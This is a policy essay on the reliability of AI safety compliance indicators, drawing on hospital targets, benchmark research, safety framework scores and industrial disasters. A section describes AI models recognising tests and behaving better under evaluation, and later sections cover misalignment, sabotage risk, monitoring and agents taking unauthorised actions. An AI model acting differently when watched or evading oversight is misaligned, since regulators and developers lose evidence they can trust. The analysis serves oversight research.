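The best evidence that England's targets worked comes from a comparison with Scotland. The two countries had the same health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service. England then limited how long patients could wait for planned hospital treatment, with strong penalties for managers who missed the targets, and Scotland did not. In *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) measured how much waiting times changed in each country and subtracted one change from the other, which removes any trend the two countries shared.

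The share of patients waiting more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data source. Even mild targets, like Scotland's, can come with misleading figures. Scotland's published figures left out some groups, such as patients who had deferred treatment, which made its performance look better than it was. These groups made up 28 percent of everyone waiting in December 2002. Scotland appeared to meet its own 12-month limit, but would have missed it under England's counting rules.

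In a second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) found that the average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland. The wait at the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeds, fell by 55 days. They also looked for the side effects that critics had predicted.

| Predicted side effect | What they found |
|---|---|
| Hospitals treat patients just before the limit | No bunching |
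| Hospitals treat fewer patients | Planned admissions rose by 11 percent relative to Scotland |
| Urgent patients wait longer | No clear evidence |
| Care gets worse | Death rates within 30 days fell on two of three measures and did not change significantly on the third |
| Hospitals take patients off the list | Hospitals under more pressure suspended and removed more patients |

The last row does look like gaming, but the increase in admissions was larger. For each extra percentage point of patients at risk of exceeding the limit, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients per quarter, removed 14 more from its waiting list and suspended 8 more. Some removals were surely proper, since patients may die or find treatment elsewhere. However, the researchers measured quality only for patients whom hospitals treated, so they would have missed any harm to those who were never admitted.

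They also measured waiting from the decision to admit a patient, which leaves out the time before it. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues that covers both periods for 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell drastically, but total waits did not, and patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before joining the list. This suggests that some of the later progress came from starting to count the wait later. It does not overturn the earlier result, which is mostly about the years before 2006, when hospitals were adding more patients to their lists.

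The four-hour emergency target is the clearest case of a target that did good even though people gamed it. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) found a very large spike in the number of patients whose wait ended at four hours. Hospitals admitted some patients to a ward mainly to stop the clock, and government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5 percent. Yet the target shortened affected patients' waits by an estimated 19 minutes and cut their 30-day death rate by 14 percent. The fall in deaths probably came from the shorter waits rather than the extra admissions.

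Gruber and colleagues had no comparison region and no data from before the target, so they had to estimate how waiting times would have been distributed without it. Their result depends on the assumption that patients whom staff hurried through before four hours were otherwise similar to the rest, which the patients' recorded characteristics supported.

A spike at a threshold can therefore come from changed records, as it did in the ambulance services, or from treating people sooner, as it mostly did in the emergency departments. If AI companies' incident reports cluster on the fifteenth day, the companies may be working to the deadline or adjusting the recorded date of discovery, and a regulator would have to look at individual cases to find out which.

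### When a target is worth having

A target is more likely to help if what it measures is valuable in itself. A patient who waits four months instead of ten is better off whatever the hospital's motive. A published safety framework, by contrast, protects nobody unless it changes what the developer does. Among the AI indicators, the time taken to contain an incident is probably the most similar to a hospital wait, since stopping an agent sooner gives it less time to do damage.

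A target also works only if there is a practical way to improve. Propper and colleagues suggest that the NHS waiting-time targets worked partly because staff agreed that long waits were a problem and because the targets came with extra money. A deadline may get a company to investigate incidents faster if it already has the engineers to do so. But if nobody knows how to do what a target requires, such as proving that a model will never deceive its users, companies may be able to meet it only by gaming it.

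The English limits also became stricter each year, from 18 months down to six, on a schedule the government announced in advance. Hospitals had time to reorganise and gained little from bunching, because a patient left waiting just under this year's limit would soon exceed next year's. The schedule also avoided the ratchet effect, because doing well did not make a hospital's future targets harder. SB 53's 15-day limit is fixed, so it gives a company that already meets it no reason to report faster.

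Penalties probably mattered too, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the targets because England introduced stricter limits, sanctions and published results for each hospital at the same time. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales; the main difference between them was the consequences for hospitals that failed. Propper and colleagues report that an earlier version of this work also found that the targets reduced waits. Bevan, who had documented the gaming, was one of its authors.

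Researchers could establish all this only because they had records that hospitals had less reason to falsify. Neither government used hospital discharge records to check performance against the targets, and the death figures came partly from a separate official register. AI regulators have few such records. The incident count and the evidence for checking it usually both come from the developer's logs.

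### Safety scores that rise with ability

AI developers already compete on benchmarks, standard tests that score each model. A safety benchmark can be a poor target even if nobody games it, because it may mostly measure how capable a model is.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. They collected scores from dozens of models on tests of abilities such as reasoning and mathematics, and combined each model's scores into one number, using the weights that best captured the differences between models. They then ranked the models by this number and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings, and the researchers considered anything below 40 percent low.

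Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with models' general ability. The correlation was 79 percent for MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62 percent for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. By comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Developers often treated MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as measures of "alignment", meaning how well a model does what people want, but people tend to prefer answers from more capable models.

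If a regulator set a minimum score on such a benchmark, a developer could reach it by training a larger model on more data. The larger model might make fewer accidental errors but also be more useful to someone planning an attack. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting this kind of general progress as progress on safety.

The models in the study, such as Llama 3, are long out of date, and the correlations may be different for the models of 2026. The method can still be used to screen a proposed indicator, but a low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general ability, not necessarily safety.

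### Publishing the best of many scores

A year later, a dispute arose over selective reporting on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released its Llama 4 models.

Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality because every score is partly luck. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the versions' true level, and the company can publish it without falsifying anything. In practice, some versions are better than others, so part of the top version's lead would reflect a real difference in quality.

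Companies could also train their models on questions and votes from the Arena. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. A model can improve this much on one kind of question without becoming much better at anything else.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclosed this. Their interest in the result is a reason to check their estimates, but the effect of picking the best of many scores follows from arithmetic.

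The same thing could happen with a safety indicator. A developer might test 27 versions of its safeguards against the same set of attacks and report only the one that blocked the most. A regulator could not tell how much of the result was luck without knowing how many versions the developer had tried. Testing the chosen version again on new attacks would give a fairer figure.

### When models recognise the test

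Recent research has found that AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. This makes indicators based on tests less reliable, even if an honest company runs every test it promised, publishes every result and gives auditors full access. People will read the results as a description of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and they may be wrong because the results only describe how it behaves in tests.

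Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2 percent of ordinary tasks. It recognises 90 percent of tests and follows the rules in all of those, and in the other 10 percent it behaves as it does in ordinary tasks. The measured violation rate will be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centred on 0.2 percent.

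A clean record is also weaker evidence of compliance when the model recognises some of the tests. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a violation would normally put the upper limit on the violation rate at 0.3 percent. If the model recognised 900 of them, only the other 100 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to 3 percent. The company can't make this correction because it doesn't know how many tests the model recognised. The model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

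The measured violation rate can also be too high, because a model that treats a scenario as fictional may do things in it that it would not do for a real customer.

Comparisons over time are also less reliable, because if next year's model recognises more tests than this year's, its violation rate may fall even though it behaves no better in ordinary use. A target could make this worse. A developer that keeps retraining a model until it passes a fixed set of tests might teach it either to follow the rules or to recognise tests, and the score would improve in both cases.

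## Does better compliance mean safer AI?

A compliance figure is evidence of safety only if the rule requires the right conduct, that conduct reduces the hazard (the potential for harm), and a smaller hazard leads to less actual harm. If any of these links is weak, compliance can rise a long way without making anyone much safer.

Suppose ten developers each have a model with one dangerous flaw, and a law requires them to test models before release. The tests find half of the flaws, and developers repair half of those found. If all ten comply, they remove 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 flaws on average, so three-quarters of the flaws remain. If only six had tested their models before the law took effect, they would have removed 1.5 flaws on average. The law would then have raised compliance from 60 to 100 percent but cut the remaining flaws by only 12 percent, from 8.5 to 7.5. With perfect tests and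 repairs, the same rise in compliance would have removed four more flaws instead of one.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

A company can meet a duty to publish a safety framework by publishing a weak one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored how much companies promised in 12 frameworks. The companies had published these frameworks after committing to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. All 12 would get the same mark on a yes/no indicator of whether each company had published a framework.

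The researchers, who worked at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework scored 0 percent if it did not mention it, 50 percent if it addressed it moderately well, and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored everything else, and two more reviewed all the scores. The overall score gives equal weight to four groups of criteria.

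| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
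| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median score was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are not only due to criteria that nobody in the industry meets.

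Some of the gaps would make compliance hard to judge, because an auditor will rarely be able to find that a company failed if its framework doesn't define failure. Under most frameworks, safeguards would start when a model gave an attacker "meaningful uplift", or something similar, but the frameworks didn't define "meaningful". None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

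A company can also stay compliant by changing its framework. xAI's draft included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. Anthropic's framework of May 2025 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already developed a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. This reasoning has some merit, but it means the company could weaken its safeguards and still be following its framework.

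The scores also have weaknesses. The criteria come from a proposal by SaferAI itself, and Stelling and colleagues call them an "aspirational benchmark". A score of 18 percent will not trouble someone who thinks nuclear power is the wrong comparison, and AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that took the nuclear industry decades. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, a connection disclosed in the study.

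The choice of weights affects the ranking. If governance counted half as much as each of the other groups, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, by 33 percent to 32. Rankings differ much more between assessors. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead. They attribute this to having scored only what the frameworks promised, while others also counted safety research and documents about particular models.

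A good framework may also be a poor guide to what a company does. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a process was present, not whether it was well designed, so a company could score well for setting capability thresholds that were far too high. Amazon scored highest for describing its security measures, at 74 percent, partly because it described them in detail over nearly three pages. OpenAI scored 40 percent and Meta 10 percent. These scores compare the companies' descriptions, not the security of their model weights. Companies may also break their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a document reporting its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing them.

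For these reasons, the study is weak evidence about which company is safest. It is much better evidence that publishing a framework demands little of a company. That conclusion only requires some of the 12 documents to be vague on important points, which readers can check because the study quotes the passage behind each score. The frameworks it examined predate SB 53's duties, and several have changed since, including Anthropic's. But SB 53 still lets each developer set its own risk thresholds.

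### Why METR thought the risk was low

Even a strict framework helps only if following it makes dangerous events less likely. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that a developer can make for a model's safety: the model lacks the ability to cause a disaster, safeguards would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. Duties to monitor models or protect their weights mainly concern safeguards. If a model is safe because it is not very capable, those duties may contribute little to its safety.

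Anthropic's August 2026 risk report made all three arguments. According to the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that if such misalignment existed, safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend.)

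In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

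Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR later received. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change before publication. The reviewers found that the evidence for the safeguards was too weak to support the conclusion, but they did not find that the safeguards were useless. Better evidence might have shown that the safeguards were more effective.

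It matters why a risk is low, because capabilities can grow faster than safeguards improve. Suppose a model makes one dangerous attempt a year and safeguards stop 90 percent of such attempts, so an average of 0.1 attempts a year succeed. Its more capable successor makes 20 attempts a year, and better safeguards stop 95 percent of them, so an average of one a year succeeds. Any indicator of how well the safeguards work would improve, but the risk would be ten times as large.

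Capabilities are growing quickly. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. An argument that a model is too weak to cause a disaster therefore needs frequent updates, and each update is harder to support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But the review considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating research.

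Anthropic itself had become less confident, raising its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity reader's summary on ai.rud.is. The company also disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use, that had lasted eleven months before anyone noticed. An indicator that recorded only whether Anthropic had classifiers would not have revealed the gap.

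A company can also reach the right conclusion without good evidence for it. In its May review of Anthropic's previous report, METR agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said that the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff, which counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including results from its own tests. A regulator that checked only whether Anthropic had published a risk assessment and whether its conclusion was correct would have missed the weak evidence.

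Compliance can also limit capabilities if a rule makes a developer stop. A commitment to halt development when safeguards are inadequate would do this if the company kept it. No company in Stelling and colleagues' study scored above 50 percent on the criterion for such a commitment. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its highest threshold but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

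### What common benchmarks leave out

Developers often support claims about their models with benchmark scores, but the most common benchmarks do not test the abilities that regulators worry about most. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, August 2026) reported that an analysis of 194,955 questions had found none that tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. These abilities are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, but according to Caban they had no coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus".

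In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined which of the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice lists as sources of large-scale risk are tested by AI benchmarks. They had a language model classify each benchmark question and checked its judgments against 597 questions that human experts had labelled. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance, leaving about 7 percent for everything else on the list.

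But the 194,955 questions came from only six benchmarks. Two of them, a general-knowledge exam called MMLU and a test of social bias called BBQ, supplied 89 percent of the questions. The other four test reasoning, common sense, truthfulness and expert knowledge. A multiple-choice question on history can't be expected to show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks, which they considered less relevant to safety, though these may help show whether a model can do AI research.

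Prandi and colleagues chose the six benchmarks largely because leading developers used them, so their result does show that good scores on popular benchmarks provide almost no information about loss of control. Other work does address that risk. METR, for example, measures models' ability to do AI research, and Anthropic's risk report has a section on misalignment. Prandi and colleagues conclude only that public benchmarks are insufficient "on their own" as evidence for regulators, which their data support. Caban raises the possibility that "no existing benchmark" can provide evidence of compliance, but establishing that would require examining far more than six.

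Tests that cover the right subject can still be too easy to pass. Caban cites a study of AI agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. Safety tests are especially prone to this, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. A developer that reports how rarely its agent misbehaved should also report how often the agent completed the task.

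### A reactor and a refinery with good figures

The last step, from hazard to harm, is the hardest to check because the worst disasters are too rare to appear in a few years of data. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are useful evidence about frequent failures but provide very little about rare ones. In older industries, hazards have become serious while the figures remained reassuring.

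In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic coolant leaking through a cracked nozzle had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressurised coolant at that spot. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's colour-coded performance indicators for the plant had all been green, the best rating.

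There had been signs of the leak. Rust and boric acid had been clogging air filters inside the reactor building since 1999, and unexplained coolant leakage had increased, although it stayed below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. An indicator that recorded only whether leakage was within the limit would not have shown the increase. The good ratings may also have delayed the discovery. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's audit office (US General Accounting Office, 2004), found that the commission regarded the plant's operator as a good performer and so carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

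Nobody was hurt, so a count of injuries would also have been reassuring. The commission later estimated that the corroded lid and other faults at the plant had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of reactor core damage over one year. That is an alarming risk for a nuclear plant, but if 100 plants had each run for a year in the same condition, there would still have been a 55 percent chance that none suffered core damage (0.994¹⁰⁰).

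On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a 170-foot tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The rate of recorded injuries at the refinery had been falling, and managers had taken this as a sign that safety was improving. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken better injury rates for acceptable control of the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

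Injury rates mostly reflect frequent accidents such as falls and cuts. A refinery can reduce these accidents with handrails and gloves while its valves and alarms deteriorate. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, also found that staff had ticked off safety requirements that nobody had met, so the refinery's compliance records were misleading as well. Better information was available from consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the explosion and reported that many workers were afraid they could die on the job.

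A gauge on the tower gave operators the same kind of false reassurance. It could measure the liquid level only near the bottom, and shortly before the explosion it showed about eight feet and falling when the true level was about 158 feet. The gauge was adequate for normal operation, but operators kept trusting it when the level was far above its range. A developer would make a similar mistake if it judged the risk of losing control of its models by how often its chatbot gives wrong answers.

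These cases show that serious hazards can exist alongside good figures, but not that they usually do. People remember Davis-Besse and Texas City because something went badly wrong there. Other American reactors also had green indicators in 2002, and later inspections found no comparable cavity in their lids. Judging how far to trust a green rating requires knowing how often plants with green ratings had serious faults and how often plants with worse ratings did. Nobody has the equivalent of either figure for frontier AI.

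### Inspections that reduced injuries

There is also good evidence that enforcing safety rules can reduce harm. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen.

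Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The larger fall in costs suggests that serious injuries declined, and that the drop wasn't only due to inspected firms discouraging workers from reporting injuries. Small injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding only those would have reduced costs by a smaller percentage than the injury rate. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or a firm's chance of survival.

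Random selection makes the result persuasive. Inspectors normally go where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces would find more injuries at the inspected ones and make inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplaces before and after inspection can make inspections look more effective than they are, because a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will tend to improve anyway. When the agency picks workplaces at random, neither problem explains a difference between inspected and uninspected workplaces.

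The researchers also used a measure of harm that did not depend on the inspections: workers' compensation claims, which injured workers file for medical costs and lost wages. Employers also keep injury logs, but inspectors check them, so an inspection may lead an employer to record injuries it previously left out. Injuries would then appear to rise because of better record-keeping.

Workplace safety was also a favourable subject because injuries were common enough to compare, and people had known for decades what caused many of them. It is reasonably clear how following a rule that requires saw guards prevents amputations, but much less clear how publishing a safety framework prevents a model from deceiving its developer.

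The study measured the effect of inspecting a workplace, including any warnings, fines and fear of another visit. It did not quantify the relationship between the compliance rate and injuries, or test whether inspections prevent disasters. It used injury figures to measure success, the same kind of figures that misled managers at Texas City, although here a fall in injuries was the benefit the researchers set out to measure.

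This evidence still suggests that compliance can be more than paperwork. It fits the experiment in Gujarat, where more honest audits led factories to pollute less. In both cases somebody checked physical conditions, and firms knew how to improve them. AI rules that share these two features are more likely to work than rules that require only a document.

### What a comparable AI study would need

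There are too few frontier developers for a study like California's, and a regulator should inspect all of them anyway. There are more organisations that use AI, so once the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, national authorities could inspect some randomly chosen employers or banks early and compare them with those still awaiting inspection.

The study would also need many incidents. By a standard approximation for independent events, a study with two equal groups needs about 3,200 incidents in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9.4 percent fall in incidents, and a little over 70 to have the same chance of detecting a 50 percent fall. There could be enough wrongly rejected loan applications for such a study, but not enough catastrophes caused by AI.

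Someone outside the inspected organisation would have to record the harm. For loans, researchers might use court records, complaints to an ombudsman or a fresh review of a random sample of rejected applications. The review would probably be best, because an inspection might prompt a bank to tell applicants how to complain, and complaints would then rise even if decisions had improved.

Shared software can also hide the effect of an inspection. If 50 banks use the same credit-scoring tool and inspecting one bank leads the supplier to fix the tool, the other 49 improve too. The inspected bank would look no better than the rest, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the inspection had no effect. They could avoid this by assigning all of a supplier's customers to early or late inspection together, but they would have far fewer independent cases to compare. They would also have to track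 updates, since a bank may replace its model several times during a study that lasts years.

A frontier developer could run a different kind of experiment on itself by randomly assigning its agents' internal tasks to the usual controls or to stricter ones, then counting how often agents took actions they had no permission to take. The same reviewers would have to search both sets of records equally thoroughly, without knowing which controls applied. Otherwise, the stricter controls might appear to cause misconduct that they only helped detect. Because every task would have at least the usual controls, the experiment would not expose anyone to extra danger.

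Such an experiment could show whether a required safeguard reduces unauthorised actions, which would be better evidence than most developers now publish. It would be weaker evidence about catastrophes, which may have different causes, as explosions and minor injuries did at Texas City. A developer could partly test how far the result applies to catastrophes by investigating whether the stricter controls would have stopped its most serious near misses.

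## How could compliance indicators be made more trustworthy?

Compliance indicators fail for different reasons, so they need different remedies. Random inspections measure overall compliance more fairly than inspections of suspected violators, and independent auditors have less reason to be lenient. Evaluation contracts prevent bad comparisons, and continuous scoring picks up changes between assessments. The designs in the table address other weaknesses.

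| Design | Problem it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired risk and control indicators | Safeguards that fall behind a model's abilities | Risk models, tests and outside checks | Where to set the thresholds |
| A full written specification | Firms that choose favourable definitions and dates | An assessor who can read internal records | Incidents that nobody found |
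| An estimate from two sources | Incidents missing from every list | A second search, separate from the company's | Incidents that one source could never see |
| Safety cases | Good figures that have little to do with safety | Expert time to write and review them | Companies arguing for the conclusion they want |
| Regulators' judgement | Companies that aim at a known number | Skilled staff | Verdicts that differ between assessors |
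| Rotating and retired indicators | Companies that neglect whatever nobody measures | Interrupted trends | Figures that rest on the company's own records |

### Matching safeguards to danger

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking two measurements so that safeguards keep up with a model's growing abilities. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of bypass attempts that succeed. When a model reaches the KRI threshold, its developer must meet a matching KCI threshold or pause development until it can.

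Both thresholds depend on a risk tolerance, the most risk that society will accept. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it, as they do in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Once the tolerance and the danger level are known, a risk model gives the minimum safeguard.

Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. If a model scores 60 percent, its developer must maintain security level 3 on a published scale of protection against theft. This is meant to keep the annual risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. They don't show the calculation, but it might go as follows, with invented figures.

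Suppose experts estimate that if criminals stole a model with this score, there would be a 20 percent chance of $500 million in damage within a year. The yearly chance of theft then has to stay below 5 percent, because 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If level 2 allows a 10 percent chance of theft and level 3 a 4 percent chance, the developer needs level 3. Its next model scores 80 percent, and experts raise the chance of damage after a theft to 50 percent. The limit on the chance of theft falls to 2 percent, so level 3 is no longer enough, even though the developer's security is as good as before.

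Besides stealing the model's weights, criminals might misuse the model through the service that ordinary customers use. Better protection of the weights would not prevent this. If the 1 percent limit covers both theft and misuse, the developer needs a second KCI for misuse and has to divide the permitted risk between the two.

Many companies already make if-then commitments in their safety frameworks (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), but the promised action is often vague. Stelling and colleagues found that one developer promised "rigorous security protocols" for capable models without defining "rigorous". It already scored the risk remaining after its safeguards on a scale up to 64, so it could easily have set a maximum score for each type of risk.

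### Where the thresholds lack evidence

The 20 percent figure is the hardest to justify in the example. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such links between abilities and risks are still difficult to establish, and a pilot study by some of the same researchers shows why. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how much an AI model would help a criminal group create and deploy malware inside a large company. Without a model, the group's chance of success was 25 percent. The experts saw five Cybench challenges in turn and, for each, estimated the group's chance of success if that challenge were the hardest the model could solve.

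Seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The other five worked in two groups, which interpreted the same evidence differently. For a challenge that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three experts in one group estimated a 55 to 60 percent chance of success, while the two in the other estimated 33 percent. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model, while the second thought that real attacks are messier than isolated puzzles. A regulator that relied on the first group would require much stronger safeguards than one that relied on the second, and more Cybench results wouldn't settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend studies that directly measure how much a model helps people carry out realistic tasks.

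Even the score can be ambiguous when some tasks weren't tested. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that one Claude model scored 55 percent on 37 Cybench tasks, but about 48 percent if five untested tasks count as failures. If a score of 50 percent triggered a requirement to strengthen security, whether the developer had to do so would depend on how those five tasks were counted.

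Other risks have less evidence behind them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert companies' thresholds into expected harm, which is the number of attacks multiplied by their chance of success and the damage each would do. They produced figures for hacking, but chose many of the inputs themselves as illustrations. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. They also found that OpenAI's threshold for hacking depended on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depended on how much harm the model would add, so the same model could cross one threshold and not the other.

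Regulators don't yet have an agreed method to adopt. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what the term means. For now, paired indicators are most useful for exposing assumptions. Unlike with a promise of rigorous security, an outsider who thinks 20 percent is too low can replace it with 40 and see that the limit on theft falls from 5 percent to 2.5.

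### A full specification for one indicator

Companies don't need to model catastrophes to calculate the share of reportable incidents they report on time, but they can still calculate it in several ways. The specification below would suit a regulator applying California's SB 53.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Event | A critical safety incident as the law defines it. An outside assessor decides, using written examples, and lists doubtful cases separately |
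| Counting rule | Events with the same cause and the same victim count as one incident |
| On time | The state receives the report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Denominator | All known incidents whose deadline fell within the year, including those the company never reported |
| Clock start | The earliest dated record of the event that reached anyone at the company, whether an alert, an employee's message or an outsider's warning |
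| Evidence | Alerts, internal messages, records of complaints and the state's receipts |
| Independent check | The assessor checks the dates of every reported incident and re-examines a random sample of events that the company classed as not reportable |
| Uncertainty | A range, with doubtful cases and missing dates counted first against the company and then in its favour |
| Revision | The assessor recalculates the figure a year later to include incidents found since |
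| Companions | Number of incidents, time from occurrence to detection, and share that outsiders found first |

The clock starts at the earliest record of an incident so that a company can't choose when it "discovered" the incident under SB 53. A report that is late by this strict measure doesn't necessarily breach the law, so the regulator should keep the legal finding separate.

Suppose a developer says it reported nine of ten incidents on time, a rate of 90 percent. The assessor finds older messages showing that two of the nine reports were late, and two more incidents that the company wrongly classed as not reportable, which brings the total to 12. For one of the seven remaining on-time reports, nobody can establish when the company first knew of the incident. The rate is therefore either 6 of 12 (50 percent) or 7 of 12 (58 percent).

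The treatment of missing data can change a compliance rate, as reports on medical devices show. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that the agency received between September 2019 and December 2022. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71 percent were on time and about 14 percent were late. The other 15 percent had missing or invalid dates. The on-time rate is therefore 71 percent if those undated or misdated reports count as late, 84 percent if the analyst excludes them and 86 percent if they count as on time.

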